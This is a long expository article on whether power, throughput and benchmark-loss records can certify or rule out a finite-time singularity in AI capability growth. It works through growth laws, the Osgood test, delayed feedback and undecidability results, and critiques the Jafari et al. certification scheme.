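# Can measurements certify or rule out a finite-time singularity in AI capability?

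## What is a finite-time singularity, and what would certify its absence?

A finite-time singularity is a definite date at which some quantity in a mathematical model goes to infinity, or "blows up". The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems now help build their successors, and some simple models of that feedback loop contain such a date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes that operators could use records they already keep, such as electrical power and benchmark scores, to prove that AI capability is not on course for a singularity. Whether measurements can prove this, or the opposite, depends first on which quantity is supposed to become infinite.

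### Growth with and without a date

Take a quantity I that starts at 1, and write dI/dt for its rate of increase. If the rate is constant, as in dI/dt = 1, the quantity rises in a straight line, I = 1 + t. If the rate is proportional to the quantity, as in dI/dt = I, growth is exponential, like money at compound interest, and I = e^t. If the rate is proportional to the square of the quantity, as in dI/dt = I², the solution is a hyperbola, I = 1/(1 − t). At t = 0, all three curves have a value of 1 and a slope of 1.

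| Time t | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential takes 0.69 units of time to double, however large it has become. The hyperbola takes half a unit for its first doubling, a quarter for the next, an eighth for the one after that, and so on. These times add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. Past t = 1 the formula can't describe a growing quantity, because it gives −1 at t = 2.

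A capability's growth rate can keep rising forever without the capability reaching infinity at a finite date, so rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) imagines a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential. After two years the capability is about three trillion times its starting value, but it is still finite on every date. Ord uses the term "singular growth" for any curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, whether or not it is a hyperbola.

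### Good's machine and Solomonoff's clock

The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

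This argument includes no rate of improvement. Successive machines could gain half a unit of capability, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never exceed the first machine by more than one unit. Predicting a date from the loop requires specifying how long each round takes and how much capability it adds.

Ray Solomonoff did so for computing hardware in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified retelling, AI has taken over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. The smooth curve 4/(4 − t) passes through these doublings and is the hyperbola from the table stretched over four years.

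In Solomonoff's own model, the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. Money spent on AI computers enlarged the community, and a larger community made computers cheaper faster. He solved the two equations together and found that the size of the community reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive level of spending, which affects only the date. If one year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, this happens after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21.

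In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls Solomonoff's process a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, since machines might think the same thoughts ever faster or think better thoughts at the same pace. Chalmers also distinguishes three senses of "singularity": a strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity), a moderate one (Good's loop, with or without an infinity) and a loose one (technological change so fast that its consequences become unpredictable). The loose sense is common. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world was now in the singularity and described the transition as part of one exponential curve. An exponential curve has no singularity in the strict sense, the only sense a mathematical certificate could address.

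### Infinity as a fault in the model

Hardly anyone who builds these models expects the infinity to occur. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field does. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid nearby, and he identified the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper as the weak point in his own. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds chance to a feedback model used by Chan and colleagues, and reports that Chan's group also interpreted the infinity as the point where the model fails.

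In the speed-doubling story, the AI designers work about a million times faster after twenty doublings than at the start, and the next doubling is due in one minute. No factory can turn a design into a working chip that quickly. The equation must have stopped holding well before then, because it leaves out the time that manufacturing takes.

The mathematics does not determine how far growth gets before it leaves the hyperbola. A process that follows the hyperbola in the table and breaks away at t = 0.999 has already grown a thousandfold. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" but thought growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within his 11 years. Chalmers grants that the known laws of physics forbid literal infinity, but adds that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of information processing. Ord argues that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time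 and still describe an enormous span of capabilities, which would make it a successful model.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), however, expect frictions to turn such growth curves into S-curves long before the singularity, as typically happens in finite natural systems. In their Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, they concede that nobody knows where the frictions would set in for automated AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a small model of how this slowdown might happen. In the model, progress gets harder as capability nears a frontier. Feedback amplifies every gain for a while, until the growing difficulty outweighs the feedback and the amplification stops. A scientific advance could push the frontier outwards and allow another period of rapid growth.

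Proving only that capability stays finite would therefore not settle much, because a finite curve could level off at twice today's capability or at a billion times it.

### What has to be measured

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky made the speed argument that computer power doubles with every two years of researchers' subjective time, so it reaches infinity four years after artificial researchers match human ones. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Both objections are still obstacles to measuring this feedback loop.

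Hanson's complaint about smartness concerns I, the measure of AI capability, which has no natural unit. Jafari and colleagues build their measure from performance on a fixed family of tasks. Ord points out that many recent economic models track AI's computing efficiency rather than its intelligence, so the supply of AI labour explodes in them.

The complaint about subjective years concerns the growth law, the function f in dI/dt = f(I). This function assigns a rate of improvement to every level of capability, including levels no system has reached. Those levels matter because growth is singular only if the total time needed to climb through all of them, the integral of 1/f(I) up to infinity, is finite.

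Nobody can observe the whole of f. What an observer can hope to estimate is its steepness at the current level, and the usual number for that is the feedback elasticity:

p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

The elasticity p is the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that goes with a 1% rise in capability. The linear, exponential and hyperbolic examples have p equal to 0, 1 and 2. If a laboratory's capability measure rises by 10% over some period while its monthly gain rises by 15%, then p was about 1.5 over that period. Growth leads to a singularity if p stays fixed above 1, but not if p never exceeds 1. But p can change as capability rises, so an estimate made this year applies only to this year's level of capability.

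Jafari and colleagues want to use data that companies and regulators can log, including power, throughput and benchmark loss. Power is the rate at which data centres draw electricity, in watts. Throughput is the number of calculations the machines carry out, or the amount of data they move, each second. Benchmark loss measures a model's errors on a fixed set of test tasks, so lower is better. Their scheme uses the loss to measure capability and treats power and throughput as limits on how fast capability can rise.

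### Four different claims

Jafari and colleagues advise operators, among other things, to "certify safety when the test says 'safe'". This conflates a certificate, a statistical test and a judgement that growth is safe, and public arguments usually add a forecast as well. To see how these differ, suppose that a laboratory has five years of records, and that the elasticity p stayed close to 0.8 throughout.

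A certificate is a proof, based on stated assumptions and measured data, that growth is not singular. For this laboratory, the proof might be that p has been below 1 so far, and if it never rises above 1 at any higher level of capability, then capability cannot reach infinity in finite time. The deduction is correct, but the records only support the claim about p so far. It is an assumption that p will not rise above 1 beyond the laboratory's present level of capability.

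A statistical test only compares two descriptions of the data at a chosen risk of error. Li and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which an observer sees the arrival time of every new research idea and must decide whether ideas are arriving at a steady rate or at a rate that rises by a fixed percentage with each idea. They calculate how many ideas the observer has to see before the chance of a wrong answer falls to the chosen level. With fewer ideas than that, a failure to detect acceleration is weak evidence that there is none. An observer who does detect acceleration has learned about the ideas that have already arrived, but not that the acceleration will continue without limit.

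A forecaster might look at the laboratory's 0.8, allow for the chance that automation will raise it, and assign a 5% probability to runaway growth before 2035. That can be a good forecast without proving or refuting anything about the growth law. Even perfect knowledge of the law would not always yield a single date. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random moments, so identical starting conditions produce a range of blow-up dates. They present their numbers as illustrations of the mathematics and warn against reading them as forecasts of AI development.

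Ruling out a singularity does not show that growth is safe, because safety depends on what people and institutions can cope with. Ord considers what would happen if AI only made research run ten times as fast, so that a path A(t) became A(10t). A capability that used to double every year would then grow about a thousandfold in a year. In the growth law, f would become 10f at every level, which leaves its elasticity unchanged, and an infinite climbing time divided by ten is still infinite. Any certificate based on assumptions about elasticity alone would therefore still hold after the speed-up.

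Ord gives several reasons to worry about speed itself. Faster AI research would probably outpace both safety work and society's ability to understand what is happening and respond. Bigger jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months over rivals would also mean a much larger lead in capability. To illustrate such speed, Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine relativity, automobiles, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, large rockets, nuclear power, fusion bombs and digital computers all arriving within a single year, which is roughly what he expected from a scientific community a hundred times the size of the one he knew.

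## Which growth laws reach infinity in finite time?

To find the time needed to climb through every level of capability, which decides whether growth is singular, divide the climb from the starting level I₀ into small steps of height dI. At level I, capability rises at the rate f(I), so a step takes dI/f(I) units of time, just as a journey takes distance divided by speed. Adding up the steps from I₀ to some higher level I₁ gives the integral of 1/f(I) between those levels. Letting I₁ rise without limit gives the time to infinity:

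T = ∫ dI / f(I), with I running from I₀ to infinity

Capability blows up at time T if T is finite. Otherwise, it eventually passes every level but remains finite at every date. The law f must also stay positive at all higher levels, because growth stops at any level where f is zero. For a single equation with a reasonably smooth f, a finite T is both necessary and sufficient for blow-up, a condition that *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) describes as well known.

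The condition that the integral is infinite is called the Osgood condition, after the mathematician William Osgood, though some papers use the name for the finite case. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) uses it that way. It also shows that the same integral still determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time after continuous random noise, a common kind, is added to the equation, provided the growth law is suitably regular and never negative.

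### Four laws near the boundary

The integral is easy to work out for some laws close to the dividing line. We start at I₀ = e, about 2.72, so that the natural logarithm of capability starts at 1.

For f(I) = I, the time to reach level I₁ is log I₁ − 1, which increases without limit. For f(I) = I log I, the time is log log I₁, because the derivative of log log I is 1/(I log I). This also increases without limit, though extremely slowly. For f(I) = I (log I)², the time is 1 − 1/log I₁, which never exceeds 1. For f(I) = I^1.001, the time is 1,000 × (e^(−0.001) − I₁^(−0.001)), which never exceeds about 999.

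| Level reached | Time if f = I | Time if f = I log I | Time if f = I (log I)² | Time if f = I^1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.93 | 0.855 | 5.9 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 2.63 | 0.928 | 12.7 |
| 10^100 | 229 | 5.44 | 0.996 | 205 |
| 10^1000 | 2,302 | 7.74 | 0.9996 | 899 |
| infinity | never | never | 1 | 999 |

Under I log I, capability follows e^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate f(I)/I equals log I and eventually exceeds any fixed rate, but capability stays finite at every finite time. Under I^1.001, capability reaches infinity in finite time, but its growth is hard to distinguish from an exponential for most of its course. I log I gives faster improvement than I^1.001 from just above the starting level up to about 10^3960. I^1.001 is faster beyond that, but those levels have no physical meaning.

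These examples also fill a gap in the rule about the feedback elasticity p, which covered a p fixed above 1 and a p that never exceeds 1. For f(I) = I (log I)^c, p is 1 + c/log I, which stays above 1 but falls towards it as capability rises. The growth is singular only if c is greater than 1. At a capability of one million, p is 1.07 for I log I and 1.001 for I^1.001, but I^1.001 reaches infinity in finite time and I log I does not.

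Ord points out that I log I begins an endless series of growth laws that are faster than exponential but not singular. Multiplying it by log log I gives a triple exponential, and multiplying again by log log log I gives a quadruple one. Raising the last factor in any of these laws to a power above 1 makes the law singular. Ord can imagine I log I arising in practice if I is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this form because it avoids an infinity. Ord still thinks the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in this kind of equation, since duplicated research or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

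Singular curves vary widely in shape. With f(I) = I (log I)² and the same start, capability is about 22,000 at t = 0.9, when the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) is at 10. With f(I) = e^I and a start at zero, capability is still below 7 at t = 0.999, though it becomes infinite at t = 1. Looking for a singularity by fitting hyperbolas would therefore test for only one of these shapes.

A period of slow progress partway through doesn't prevent a singularity either. If progress between levels 10 and 20 takes an extra century, T increases by a century but remains finite. Since the test covers all levels, Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can't determine whether a singularity will occur without strong assumptions about f.

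### Bounds in place of an exact law

For AI, we could at most hope to establish lower or upper bounds on f. Mathematicians use such bounds by comparing two quantities that start at the same value. If the first always grows at least as fast as the second does at the same value, it never falls behind. So if the second reaches infinity in finite time, the first must too.

Suppose capability I always grows at a rate dI/dt of at least aI^p, with constants a > 0 and p > 1. The slowest such growth, dI/dt = aI^p, reaches infinity after a time I₀^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where I₀ is the starting capability, so capability must reach infinity by then. With I₀ = 1 and a = 0.1 per year, that time is 20 years for p = 1.5 and 100 years for p = 1.1.

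Jafari and colleagues prove this result and also state a version in which the lower bound applies only above some threshold. That version contains a mistake. For a capability that starts at I₀, below the threshold I₁, they give the latest possible blow-up time as (I₁^(1−p) − I₀^(1−p))/(a(p − 1)), which is always negative. With a = 1, p = 2, I₀ = 1 and I₁ = 2, the formula puts that time half a unit before the start. Capability also might never blow up, because it could stall at 1.5, where the bound doesn't apply. Assuming that capability reaches the threshold, and measuring time from that point, fixes both problems. In the example, capability then blows up within half a unit of reaching 2.

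Ruling out a blow-up takes an upper bound of the form

dI/dt ≤ a(t) φ(I)

where φ depends only on capability and a only on time. In the scheme of Jafari and colleagues, a(t) represents the rate at which machines can supply useful computation. Dividing both sides by φ(I) and adding up over time gives a form of the Bihari–LaSalle inequality:

∫ ds / φ(s), from I(0) to I(t) ≤ ∫ a(s) ds, from 0 to t

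The left side is the time that the growth so far would have taken at speed φ. The right side is the elapsed time weighted by a(t), so an hour at a = 2 counts as two hours. If φ meets the Osgood condition, the left side grows without bound as capability goes to infinity. If a(t) also has a finite integral over every finite period, the right side is finite on every date, so capability is finite too.

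The proof needs both assumptions, as the hyperbola I = 1/(1 − t) shows. It becomes infinite at t = 1, and its growth rate, 1/(1 − t)², can be factored into a(t) × φ(I) in two ways, each of which violates one assumption. With a(t) = 1 and φ(I) = I², a(t) has a finite integral up to t = 1, but φ fails the Osgood condition. With a(t) = 1/(1 − t) and φ(I) = I, φ is the same as in ordinary exponential growth and meets the Osgood condition, but the integral of a(t) up to t = 1 is infinite.

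Showing that capability feeds back on itself no more than proportionally is therefore not enough to rule out a singularity. It must also be shown that a(t) has a finite integral, which is harder if AI helps to expand the supply of chips and power. Suppose that this supply, C, plays the role of a(t), and that capability and supply both grow at the rate C × I. If C were fixed, capability would grow only exponentially. But if both start at 1, they stay equal, so dI/dt = I² and both blow up at t = 1. In a loop like this, assuming that a(t) has a finite integral amounts to assuming that there is no singularity, so the assumption needs support from outside the loop, such as a physical limit on supply.

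A multiplier that fades quickly enough can also prevent a blow-up when φ fails the Osgood condition. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) shows that the solution of dI/dt = a(t)b(I) blows up if and only if the integral of 1/b from the starting level to infinity is smaller than the integral of a over all time. The outcome can therefore depend on the starting level as well as on the growth law. For example, if b = I² and a = e^(−t), the integral of a is 1. From a starting level of 2, the integral of 1/b is 0.5, so capability blows up, at t = 0.69. From a starting level of 0.5, the integral of 1/b is 2, so capability does not blow up and levels off at 1.

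Jafari and colleagues describe their conditions for blow-up as necessary and sufficient. That is true of the integral test when f is known exactly, but their two inequalities don't cover every growth law. The law I (log I)² blows up, yet for every p above 1 it eventually falls below aI^p, so the lower-bound theorem doesn't apply. The upper-bound theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only laws that don't blow up. A system that satisfies neither inequality may or may not blow up.

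### Feedback that takes time

The equations so far assume that a gain in capability speeds up research at the same instant. Ord objects that feedback in AI research comes in rounds: a laboratory has to build a system before that system can help to build the next one. If each round adds f(I) to capability, then

I(n + 1) = I(n) + f(I(n))

where n counts the rounds. Take f(I) = I², a start at 1 and rounds that last one unit of time. The continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1, when the version with rounds has only just reached 2. After that it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is roughly doubly exponential growth, but it is finite after every round.

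The outcome changes if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the time a round takes its generation time, and proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound as the rounds accumulate.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If capability stays below some bound however many rounds take place, it can't become infinite either. Together the conditions are also sufficient. If both hold and the generation times add up to S, some round takes capability past any finite level we choose, and that round ends before S because infinitely many rounds follow it. Capability therefore passes every finite level before S, which is what a singularity means.

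One of Ord's two examples shows how little the size of the gains matters to whether a singularity occurs. Round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620 in four rounds, which take only 2.08 units of time in total. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit as rounds are added, so there is never a singularity.

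In the other example, round n takes time 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability has grown by 2.08 after four rounds and by about 100 at time 64. The round times add up to about 100.6, but the gains add up without limit, so capability becomes infinite at about time 100.6.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who extended Solomonoff's model, found the same threshold for computer speed. If the nth generation of machines designs its successor n times as fast as the first generation did, the design times shrink as 1/n and add up to infinity. If it works n² times as fast, they add up to 1.64 times the first design time.

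Generation time is different from doubling time, the more familiar statistic. In the example with one-unit rounds and f(I) = I², the doubling time falls from 1 in the first round to 0.63, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 in the next four, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. There is still no singularity, because the rounds never get shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long initial training run) and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

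Any minimum generation time rules out a finite-time singularity. If each generation takes at least a day, at most about 3,650 generations fit into ten years, and a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum. The same holds for a continuous equation in which research speed depends on capability a fixed time D earlier, dI/dt = f(I(t − D)). During the first stretch of length D, the rate depends only on capability before the start, so capability is still finite at the end of that stretch. The same argument applies to each later stretch, so capability is finite at every later time.

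The minimum delay has to apply to all of the feedback, because a positive average delay doesn't rule out blow-up. Suppose that improvement today depends on the average of I² over the past year, so that some of the feedback acts at once and some after twelve months. The average delay is six months, but capability still blows up. Once it reaches a large level M, feedback from the gains made after that moment is enough to carry it to infinity within about 3/√M years. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* covers equations with a spread of delays.

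This matters for AI because its feedback loops run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and redesigning the software scaffold around a model can take seconds. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same, and thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of the whole process can come arbitrarily close to zero. This is a plausible judgement about engineering, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

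If each round has a minimum length and multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord expects super-exponential growth while automation shortens the rounds from human to machine speed. Growth would then settle into a fast exponential and finally level off as capability approaches some ceiling.

But a minimum generation time does not by itself limit how much capability each round can add. If the law dI/dt = I² is applied in rounds of 0.001 time units, each round adds 0.001 × I². Capability stays close to the continuous law's hyperbola until it is in the hundreds. Starting from 1,000, one round doubles it, and six rounds take it above 10^16. A certificate based on minimum generation time would correctly rule out a finite-time singularity in this process, but it would be almost useless to anyone living through it.

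### Equations that no algorithm can classify

For each of the laws above, a short calculation shows whether it reaches infinity in finite time. *Computability, noncomputability and undecidability of maximal intervals of IVPs* (Graça, Zhong and Buescu, 2009) proves that no general method can determine this for every law, even when the equations are known exactly. An IVP, or initial-value problem, is an equation dx/dt = f(t, x) together with a starting point, and its maximal interval is the longest stretch of time over which a solution exists.

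The theorem covers initial-value problems in which f is analytic and both f and the starting point are computable. Analytic means that f equals a power series near each point where it is defined. Computable means that a program can calculate the values to any desired accuracy. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every problem in this class, whether the solution lasts forever.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. For each program, Graça and colleagues construct an equation whose solution is an infinite series in t. While the program runs, each step adds a term large enough that the series would diverge at t = 3 if the program never stopped. Once the program stops, the remaining terms are tiny and the series converges for all t. The solution therefore exists for all t exactly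 when the program stops, so an algorithm that could decide which of these equations have solutions for all t could also solve the halting problem.

In these equations the rate of growth depends only on time, with no feedback, so φ is constant in the notation of the upper bound and the Osgood condition holds. Nobody can decide in general whether a(t) has a finite integral over every finite period.

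Feedback alone can also make it impossible to decide, in general, whether a growth law reaches infinity in finite time. Graça and colleagues show how to build a computable law dx/dt = f(x) in which x takes 1/2^a(i) units of time to climb from each whole number i to the next, for any computable sequence of whole numbers a(i). Suppose a(i) is 0 if a chosen program is still running after i steps and i if it has stopped. If the program never stops, every level takes one unit of time, so the climb never ends. If it does stop, each remaining level takes at most half as long as the one before, and x reaches infinity at a finite date. Deciding whether this law is singular therefore requires deciding whether the program stops, which no program can do in every case. The law is continuous but not analytic. Graça and colleagues use the construction for a related purpose, to produce a law that certainly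 blows up, but at a date that no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy.

An algorithm can provably follow a solution forward and produce later and later dates up to which the solution is certain to exist. These dates approach the solution's true end, if it has one, but the algorithm may not indicate how close they are. If the solution survives past 2035, the algorithm will eventually confirm it, but if the solution blows up before then, the algorithm may run forever without revealing it.

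The same problem arises in less contrived equations. *Boundedness of the domain of definition is undecidable for polynomial ODEs* (Graça, Buescu and Campagnolo, 2007) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system of polynomial differential equations, whether a solution reaches infinity in finite time. Such systems are common in science, for instance in models of predators and prey. The proof builds a polynomial system that imitates a computer step by step. It then adds a variable that starts at −1, falls while the program runs and rises once the program has stopped. The system also includes the reciprocal of that variable, which becomes infinite when the variable reaches zero. Polynomials of degree 56 are enough for the proof.

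Blow-up can be undecidable for a reason that has little to do with an equation's dynamics. The equation dx/dt = α(x² − 1)t, starting from x = 3, blows up in finite time if α is above zero and otherwise has a solution that lasts forever. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a computable number is exactly zero or slightly above it, so no algorithm can always tell whether this equation blows up. *Computational bounds on polynomial differential equations* (2008) shows that blow-up is still undecidable for polynomial equations when a computer can compare all the coefficients exactly.

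Whether a solution to a polynomial system exists up to a given time is also undecidable, as *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2016) notes.

According to Graça and colleagues, it is possible to decide whether solutions blow up for two families of equations. Linear systems with continuous coefficients never do. For a single equation dx/dt = f(x) in which f is a polynomial, an algorithm can find the answer by computing the integral of 1/f, so a law such as dI/dt = I² is easy to classify. The full model of Jafari and colleagues is not generally in either family, because it couples capability to compute, data, energy and capital.

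Undecidability rules out a universal method, but not proofs about particular equations. The upper bound a(t)φ(I) can still show that many systems never blow up, including systems far too complicated to solve. But any procedure that never gives a wrong answer will fail to give an answer for some equations in each undecidable class. Anyone who certifies such systems therefore has to choose a sufficient condition in advance and accept that some systems that never blow up will fail it.

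## How would a certificate be built from power, throughput and benchmark loss?

Jafari and colleagues use the upper bound a(t)φ(I) as their sufficient condition, and most of their paper explains how an operator could estimate the two factors from ordinary records. A separate calculation adds up measured elasticities to see whether the total exceeds 1. They do not try any of this on real data. Their one worked example is an algebraic model of a computing build-out driven by its own capital, and they leave out their robustness theorems.

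### From benchmark losses to capability

The operator starts by choosing a set of test tasks and freezing the prompts, test sets and scoring. Each task gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. If L is today's loss on a task and L_ref was the loss on some reference date, capability is

I = Σ w log(L_ref / L)

summed over the tasks. Capability is 0 on the reference date and rises by 1 whenever the average loss (the weighted geometric mean) falls by a factor of 2.72. Suppose there are two tasks of equal weight. If the loss has fallen from 2 to 1 on one and from 1 to 0.8 on the other, capability is now 0.46.

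Taken literally, this measure can't go to infinity. Jafari and colleagues assume that every task has a floor, a loss above zero that no model can beat. If the floor is 0.5 on both tasks in the example, capability can never exceed 1.04. The limit is easy to miss because their formula begins with each loss divided by its floor, and the floors cancel once the reference date is set to zero. With true floors, the definition rules out infinite capability whatever the power measurements are, and no law of the form aI^p with p above 1 could hold for long. If an operator guesses a floor too high, a model may beat it, but capability would still become infinite only if the loss on some task fell to zero. Using the loss minus the floor would allow infinite capability, but that would then mean reaching the floor of a fixed test. The remaining steps make sense only for a measure without such a limit, so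 we assume such a measure from here on.

### The capability factor and the resource ceiling

The next step splits the rate of improvement in two:

dI/dt = Φ(I) × Z

The capability factor Φ(I) determines how much a unit of effort adds at each level of capability I, and it replaces φ in the upper bound. Effort, Z, is roughly C^α D^β E^ε η(I)^γ, where C is computing throughput, D is data, E is energy and η is the efficiency of the algorithms. For instance, if α = 0.5, doubling throughput increases effort by 41%. Efficiency depends on I because more capable AI can find better algorithms.

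No meter reads Z directly, so the scheme limits it through three things that operators do log. The first limit comes from power. After subtracting losses and cooling, the operator divides what is left by the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit, which gives a maximum number of bits per second. Input-output bandwidth and memory bandwidth each give another number of bits per second. Multiplying by σ, the largest capability gain that one processed bit can produce, turns the smallest of the three into the resource ceiling:

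a(t) = σ × min(power limit, input-output limit, memory limit)

Taking the minimum of the limits is sensible, since a training run can't go faster than its tightest bottleneck. But Jafari and colleagues define σ as the gain per bit *erased*, then apply it unchanged to bits sent along a cable or read from memory. If a chip erases a million bits while processing each bit it reads, one input bit could yield a gain of up to a million times σ. Actual improvement could then exceed the supposed input-output ceiling, so each limit needs its own constant.

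The bigger problem is that σ is fixed. Suppose the machines never change and process N bits a year, and let Φ(I) = I. With a fixed σ, capability can grow no faster than exponentially. But if better algorithms make the gain per bit proportional to capability, so that σ = sI, capability can grow at a rate of sN × I². At that rate, with sN = 0.1 per year and a starting capability of 1, capability reaches infinity after ten years with no increase in power. Fixing σ therefore rules out by assumption the software-driven runaway growth that Good's argument is about.

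If σ is meant as the maximum over every possible algorithm, it is constant, but no log contains it. An operator can estimate only the gain per bit with today's algorithms, which may rise.

Scaling data help only indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that capability has looked close to log-linear in training compute over many orders of magnitude, which suggests a roughly constant elasticity. It reports no direct estimates of whether that elasticity changes as algorithms improve, and it lists measurements of compute and capability from after 2024 among the data it would like to have. Even with a constant elasticity, the gain per bit can change. If the elasticity is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles capability, and each further unit of compute then adds half as much as before.

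### Adding up the elasticities

The elasticity calculation asks how much faster improvement becomes when capability rises by 1%, counting every route by which this could happen:

p_tot = q + γξ + αu_C + βu_D + εu_E

Here q is the elasticity of Φ and ξ is the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency, both with respect to capability. u_C, u_D and u_E are the percentage rises in compute, data and energy that go with a 1% rise in capability. Suppose q is 0.4, and better algorithms add 0.2, compute adds 0.5 × 0.4, data adds 0.3 × 0.2 and energy adds 0.1 × 0.4. The total is 0.9, just under the threshold.

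The operator estimates the slopes by regressing the logarithm of one series on the logarithm of another within a moving window. Jafari and colleagues also use growth rates to cap the elasticity of compute. If the supply of chips grows by 30% a year, their efficiency by 20% and the company's capital by 100%, the cap is (0.3 + 0.2)/1, or 0.5. They discount synthetic data, so if a synthetic sample is worth a quarter of a real one, 10 million real samples and 20 million synthetic ones count as 15 million.

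But the 0.5 is an elasticity with respect to *capital*, and the formula for p_tot needs elasticities with respect to *capability*. Jafari and colleagues define the sum correctly but later insert the capital elasticities without converting them. Converting them means multiplying by the percentage rise in capital that goes with a 1% rise in capability. Omitting this step can produce errors in either direction.

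If dI/dt = I^0.5 × C^0.5 and compute equals capital, the capital version of the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which passes. But if capital grows as the cube of capability, the equation becomes dI/dt = I², which blows up in finite time, and the correct total is 2. The capital version can also give a false alarm. If dI/dt = I^0.5 × C^0.8, and compute and capital both grow as e^t, it gives 1.3, but capability settles into exponential growth as e^(1.6t) and the correct total tends to 1.

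Jafari and colleagues also make a mistake in their treatment of diminishing returns. They drop one power of effort, Z, when they convert the slope of the loss curve into a rate of improvement. Suppose effort grows at a steady percentage rate and the loss above the floor falls as Z^(−0.5). Four times the effort then halves the remaining loss, so it also halves the speed at which the loss falls, but their formula doubles that speed. This overstates the feedback from resources, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false certificate.

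Even a correct sum can't distinguish feedback from growth driven by outside funding. If rising budgets alone pushed capability I along the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, there would be no feedback, yet a regression of log dI/dt on log I would give an elasticity of about 1.1 around month ten. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the general point that the slope of a benchmark curve alone can't diagnose self-amplification. The measurements it proposes instead include how much a capability gain raises later research productivity, what fraction of that gain survives the development pipeline, how long a development cycle takes and how quickly further progress gets harder.

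Operating statistics cannot replace measurements of power, throughput and benchmark loss. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this figure does not estimate the growth exponent, partly because OpenAI's available compute had also increased.

### The decision rule

Jafari and colleagues certify growth as non-singular when two conditions hold. The estimate of p_tot must be at most 1, and the data must satisfy

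dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × a(t)

with a Φ that meets the Osgood condition. They regard a singular regime as possible if p_tot exceeds 1 over some period in which the resource ceiling isn't what limits growth. In that case their lower-bound formula also gives a latest date. If capability is 100 and grows at least as fast as 0.1 × I^1.5 per year, it must blow up within two years, provided the bound goes on holding all the way up.

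The printed rule divides Φ by the ceiling instead of multiplying by it. The paper elsewhere calls any such division a typographical error, and it must be one, because otherwise doubling the power supply would halve the fastest growth the bound allows.

The paper contains three elasticity conditions, so it is harder to know which one they intend. The table applies each at the 5% level to an estimate with a standard error of 0.2.

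| Estimate of elasticity | Certify unless the test rejects "p is at most 1" | Certify if the estimate is at most 1 | Certify if the upper confidence limit is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.2 | yes | no | no |

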